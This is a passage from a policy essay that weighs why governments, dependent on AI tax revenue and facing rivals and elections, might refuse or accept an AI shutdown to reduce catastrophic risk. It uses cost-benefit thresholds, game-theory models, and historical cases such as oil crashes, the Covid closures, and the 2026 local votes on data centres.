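The difference matters because some expert estimates of the risk meet only one of the thresholds. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. A shutdown that eliminated a 5% risk would meet the 2-point threshold but not the 8-point one, while a shutdown that eliminated a 10% risk would meet both.

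Ten years' GDP is too low a figure for a catastrophe that kills everyone. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, and GDP per person is about $85,000, so the loss of the whole population would equal about 118 years' GDP. The assumed loss from a shutdown may also be too low. If a permanent shutdown cost 5% of GDP every year, and the government discounted future losses at 5% a year, the total would equal one year's GDP today. The table shows how many percentage points of risk a shutdown has to remove in each case.

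| Cost of the shutdown | Harm of 10 years' GDP, counted in full | Harm of 10 years' GDP, a quarter counted | Harm of 118 years' GDP, counted in full | Harm of 118 years' GDP, a quarter counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of GDP, once | 2 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.7 |
| 5% of GDP every year | 10 | 40 | 0.8 | 3.4 |

Jones instead assumes that companies will develop AI, and calculates how much a country should spend on making it safer. In most of his scenarios it should spend at least 1% of GDP a year, and the average across his simulations is above 8%. The main exceptions are scenarios where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. In earlier work he found that people should accept fairly large risks from AI if it lowers death rates, for instance by curing diseases. In that case a shutdown would lead to more deaths as well as lost money, and the loss in the formula would have to include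 those deaths.

### If rivals keep their AI running

A country that shuts down alone may remove very little of the risk. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10%, and stopping one country's AI lowers it to 9%. That reduction isn't enough to justify the shutdown, even if the government counts all the harm. A joint shutdown that removed all 10 points would be justified even if each government counted only a quarter of the harm. The same leaders could therefore reasonably refuse to shut down alone but agree to a joint shutdown.

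Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a similar choice with game theory. Two rival states, one of them ahead, each decide whether to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work) or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that would harm both. The result depends mostly on how bad each state thinks the catastrophe would be, compared with the value of winning safely:

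- **Both pause** if they think it would be so bad that racing makes no sense whatever the other does.
- **Both race** if they fear the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- **Either can happen** if both would prefer a joint pause but neither wants to pause alone. The outcome then depends on trust.
- **Only the state that is behind races** if it sees a chance to overtake a cautious leader.

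Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest. They think the room for one is still limited but expect it to grow as more people recognize the danger. Critics such as the American Enterprise Institute reply that a moratorium by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage.

Their model is about stopping development, so neither state has to give up income from AI it already uses. A shutdown would take that income from both, so each would have to fear the catastrophe more before it agreed. The loss would matter less to their rivalry if both lost a similar share of revenue, since neither would fall behind, than if one depended on AI far more than the other.

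### Why the costs weigh more than the danger

A finance ministry can estimate how much tax revenue a shutdown would lose next year and name the companies that would have paid it. But nobody can identify the people a shutdown would save, and experts disagree about whether anyone needs saving. If the shutdown works, voters will see a recession and no catastrophe, just as they would if there had been no danger.

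*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) examines how voters judge leaders who send troops abroad. Voters know less than the leader about whether a war is wise, so they judge the decision by how the war turns out. They may then remove a leader who made the best possible decision in a difficult case. A president who shut AI down on the basis of secret test results would run the same risk.

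The people who would lose from a shutdown are also easier to organize than the people it would protect. AI companies, their shareholders and chip workers know what they would lose, while a catastrophe would harm almost everyone, including people with no lobby. People whose benefits are funded by AI taxes may also oppose a shutdown. Even in Saudi Arabia, where public employees could not vote the king out, he restored their allowances only seven months after cutting them.

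#### Leaders who gamble

Downs and Rocke also describe *gambling for resurrection*, in which a leader continues a losing war because stopping would mean removal from office. The war will probably end badly for the country, but continuing it gives the leader some chance of staying in power.

The same incentive could lead a government to keep AI running. Suppose a president who is behind in the polls has a 40% chance of re-election if AI keeps the economy growing, a 5% chance after the recession a shutdown would cause, and no chance if there is a catastrophe before the election. If this president cares only about staying in office, shutting AI down makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe before the election is above 87.5%. For a popular president whose chances would drop from 80% to 70%, it makes sense if that probability is above 12.5%.

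*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) presents a model in which leaders close to losing office prefer risky options and secure leaders avoid them, even when voters know as much as the leader does. Its main case is Germany's decision in the First World War to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, even though German leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war.

A weak leader won't always refuse to shut AI down. A president who is certain to lose the election either way has no career reason to keep AI running, and might prefer to leave office as the person who stopped it. The dangerous case is a leader who expects to lose power after a shutdown but could keep it without one. According to Gaidar, Soviet leaders feared they would lose power if they cut food imports or the arms industry.

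#### Groups that wait for someone else to pay

Everyone may agree that a shutdown is necessary and still disagree about who should pay for it. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) explains why governments let large deficits continue long after everyone can see that they have to end. In the model, a shock reduces tax revenue and someone has to accept higher taxes. Each group holds out in the hope that another will give in first, because whoever gives in pays more.

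Suppose two groups have to share a permanent tax of $10 billion a year, and the group that gives in pays 70% of it. The group that holds out saves $4 billion a year compared with giving in, which is worth $80 billion today at an interest rate of 5%. If the unsolved crisis costs each group $1 billion a month, a group gains by waiting another month if the other is more than 1.25% likely to give in during that month. If the group that gives in pays 90% instead, a chance of about 0.6% is enough, so more unequal burdens lead to longer delays.

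Alesina and Drazen found that groups often accept terms they had rejected earlier. The plan that ended France's crisis in 1926 closely resembled one from 1924. Agreement usually came after one side had become politically dominant, and the poor often paid more than their share.

A similar dispute after an AI shutdown could determine how long the budget crisis lasted, and leaders who expected such a dispute would have another reason to refuse a shutdown. Delay before a shutdown could last even longer than in the model, because waiting brings in money while AI keeps running, whereas inflation in a deficit crisis makes waiting painful and eventually forces someone to give in.

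### What American officials say

Some American officials already argue that slowing AI down would do too much harm to the economy. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", according to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks clarifies he remains opposed to AI bailouts*. Some people took this as a call for the government to rescue AI companies, but he denied that the next day.

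Sacks went further in May 2026, two months after leaving the post. He wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" and that AI had accounted for 75% of economic growth in the first quarter (Bove, 2026, *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*).

The 75% figure has a basis in official data, but it does not support his conclusion. The economy grew at a 2% rate, and investment in computers, other information equipment, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points of that. Not all of this spending was for AI, and some of it went to imported equipment, which doesn't add to GDP. Even without the whole contribution, the economy would still have grown by about 0.5%.

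A sudden stop would do more damage than that, because existing investment would disappear too and share prices would fall. Baker estimated that an AI crash would reduce GDP by 3% to 4%. He assumed that people cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, uses 2 cents, which would lower the estimated loss to about 2.4% to 3%. Sacks's 2025 warning of a recession was therefore reasonable, although nearly all of the economy keeps running during a recession.

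Sacks was talking about growth, not tax revenue. AI probably supplies only a few percent of federal revenue, so the government's reluctance to slow it down must have other causes, including competition. In January 2026 Sacks warned that pessimism could make the country lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). In April the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated Trump's declaration that America would win it. If the government came to depend on AI revenue, it would be even more reluctant to slow AI down.

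### Could AI income change what governments want?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago builds on Rudolf Laine's argument that AI able to replace workers would give society less reason to care about people. Governments pay for schools and roads partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If most revenue came from AI companies, Drago expects governments to lose that incentive, as many oil states have.

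*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that states have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given citizens influence even where they can't vote. AI could replace people in all these roles. Elections might continue, but governments would have less reason to respond to the results, and AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew.

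#### Do rentier states neglect their people?

Oil states give this argument only partial support. Drago himself cites Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a token tax on AI, wrongly describes most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia as living in "abject poverty".

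Rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes may still spend a great deal on them if they fear unrest. Iraq's government protected public pay in 2026 by stopping almost all other spending. A government like that would refuse to shut AI down because it needed the AI revenue to keep people content.

#### What follows for a shutdown

A government that needed its citizens less might also give less weight to the harm AI could do to them, which would raise the threshold in the worked example. This effect is limited, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the leaders too. Citizens would also find it harder to force a shutdown. But a government that didn't have to please voters could more easily impose a recession on them.

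The bigger obstacle to a shutdown may be the government's reliance on AI for its army and police. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of the work that soldiers and police do. A government that relied on AI to guard it would disarm itself by ordering a complete shutdown, however much money it had saved.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect weaker limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. They argue that the more value companies lose by following a rule, the more they gain by getting around it, and that countries with strict limits may fall behind those without them. This argument is about profit and competition, so it would apply even to a government that collected no tax from AI.

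Drago writes that, unlike oil, advanced AI can't run out and that "once we have it, it's here to stay". He is right that AI can't be depleted, but a government can still shut it down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. An argument that relies on this assumption can't show that nobody would interrupt AI progress.

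*Position* urges governments to pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The tax could make governments more likely to refuse a shutdown, because it would pay for public services and everyone who relied on them would have a reason to oppose shutting AI down.

### Governments and voters that accepted a loss

Governments sometimes give up income deliberately. South Sudan did so in 2012, although its leaders underestimated the cost and Sudan was already taking some of its oil.

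#### The closures of 2020

In 2020 governments closed shops, schools and workplaces to slow the spread of Covid-19. By Jones's figures, the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while facing a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He doubts that 4% was the ideal amount. His earlier study with Hall and Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and found that society would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

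Many people stayed at home out of fear, so governments imposed only part of the loss. The closures were also easier to accept than an AI shutdown would be. Few people could doubt the danger, because hospitals were filling up. Most people expected the closures to end within weeks or months, and other countries were closing at the same time. Rich governments could borrow cheaply to replace lost wages, and lenders could expect tax revenue to recover.

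#### The data-centre votes of 2026

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres and chose restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Several towns in Ohio banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and others banned them completely. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

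*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reported that citizens had started more than half of the measures and that 77% of voters opposed the data centres. Opponents mainly complained about electricity bills and pollution. Few seem to have been voting on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.

Many voters also saw data centres as a drain on public money. Texas exempts them from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes a local organizer who said that rural Texans connected such tax breaks with school closures. Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium on new data centres, won the election for governor.

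These results show that an organized industry can lose even when the president supports it. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) reports that Trump had defended data centres before the election. The results also show that a politician can gain votes by opposing AI projects, which weakens the assumption that limiting AI must be unpopular.

But most of these voters gave up income their towns did not yet have. A place that already depends on data centres, such as Loudoun County, would find it much harder to close them. A town that bans a data centre also doesn't stop AI, because the company can build it elsewhere. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory.

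The table compares the three cases with an AI shutdown.

| | South Sudan, 2012 | Covid closures, 2020 | Data-centre votes, 2026 | AI shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could people already see the harm? | Yes, Sudan was taking oil | Yes | Yes, in bills and pollution | Not clearly |
| Did they expect to get the income back? | Yes | Yes | No, but most had none yet | No, if permanent |
| Did rivals lose too? | Yes, Sudan lost its fees | Yes | No | Only with an agreement |
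| Did they give up existing income? | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | Yes |

If one country shut AI down permanently before any disaster, none of the conditions that made these losses acceptable would be present. A temporary shutdown that several countries joined after a serious AI accident would be much more like 2020.

### Is refusal a mistake?

The history of oil crashes gives the governments that earn most from AI today little reason to fear collapse. AI supplies at most about 18% of South Korea's expected revenue, and probably a smaller share for most other governments. The oil exporters that became unstable after 1986 depended heavily on oil and had little oil income per person. Governments with savings or good credit mostly survived larger losses than South Korea would face. South Korea's leaders would be misreading these cases if they refused a shutdown for fear that the state would fail.

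Democratic leaders who shut AI down could still reasonably expect to lose the next election. Norway's government fell in 1986 over a petrol tax meant to replace lost oil revenue, though the country remained stable and rich. For such leaders, losing office is the more realistic fear. It is a poor reason for a country to accept a serious risk of catastrophe, but it may well be why a leader refuses a shutdown.

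The state that gets 70% of its revenue from AI is closer to Iraq's position in its worst month. The oil record suggests that a poor and highly dependent exporter has at most about a one-in-four chance of losing its government because of a long slump, and a permanent stop could be worse. Suppose a shutdown adds 25 percentage points to the leaders' risk of losing power, and they care only about keeping it. They would refuse unless it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 25 points, even though the country as a whole might benefit from a cut of only 2.

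However much a government depends on AI, it can more easily defend refusing a shutdown on the grounds that rivals will continue, provided it is seriously trying to reach an agreement with them. If it isn't, each country can use the other as an excuse.

The choice also gets harder with time. A shutdown costs the government least while AI supplies little of its revenue, but the evidence of danger is probably weakest then too. By the time the evidence is strong, the government may depend on that revenue to pay for pensions and public jobs.

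### A smaller or slower stop

Governments could ban only the most dangerous AI systems and leave ordinary ones running. Suppose this costs 2% of GDP, compared with 20% for a full shutdown, and removes half of the risk. Leaders who give a harm equal to ten years' GDP only a quarter of its full weight would accept the partial ban if the total risk were above 1.6%, but would accept a full shutdown only if it were above 8%. Researchers' median estimates of 5% or 10% would exceed the lower threshold. A partial ban works only if the danger comes mainly from systems that the government can identify and separate from the rest. If widely used models are already dangerous, it removes much less of the risk.

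A gradual shutdown would give a government time to replace the revenue and people time to find other work. If the government stopped a fifth of all AI use at once and another fifth each year, the country would face the equivalent of two more years at the full level of risk. If the danger is spread evenly over 20 years, that is a tenth of the total, so the gradual plan would keep nine-tenths of the benefit of an immediate shutdown. If experts expect a catastrophe within months, the gradual plan is nearly useless unless the most dangerous systems stop first.

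Shutting AI down slowly might only partly protect the budget, because revenue from taxes on capital gains and pay in shares would fall long before the last system stopped. AI companies would also have years to lobby for a reversal, and the next government might agree. In Alesina and Drazen's model, partial measures can bring the full solution forward, but they can also delay it by making the crisis less painful and so reducing the pressure to act.

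Some preparations would help with any kind of stop. A government could invest AI revenue abroad, as Norway does with its oil money, and avoid using it for permanent spending. It could also settle which taxes would rise after a shutdown and who would receive compensation before each group knew how much it stood to lose. South Korea could still do much of this before its new programmes start.
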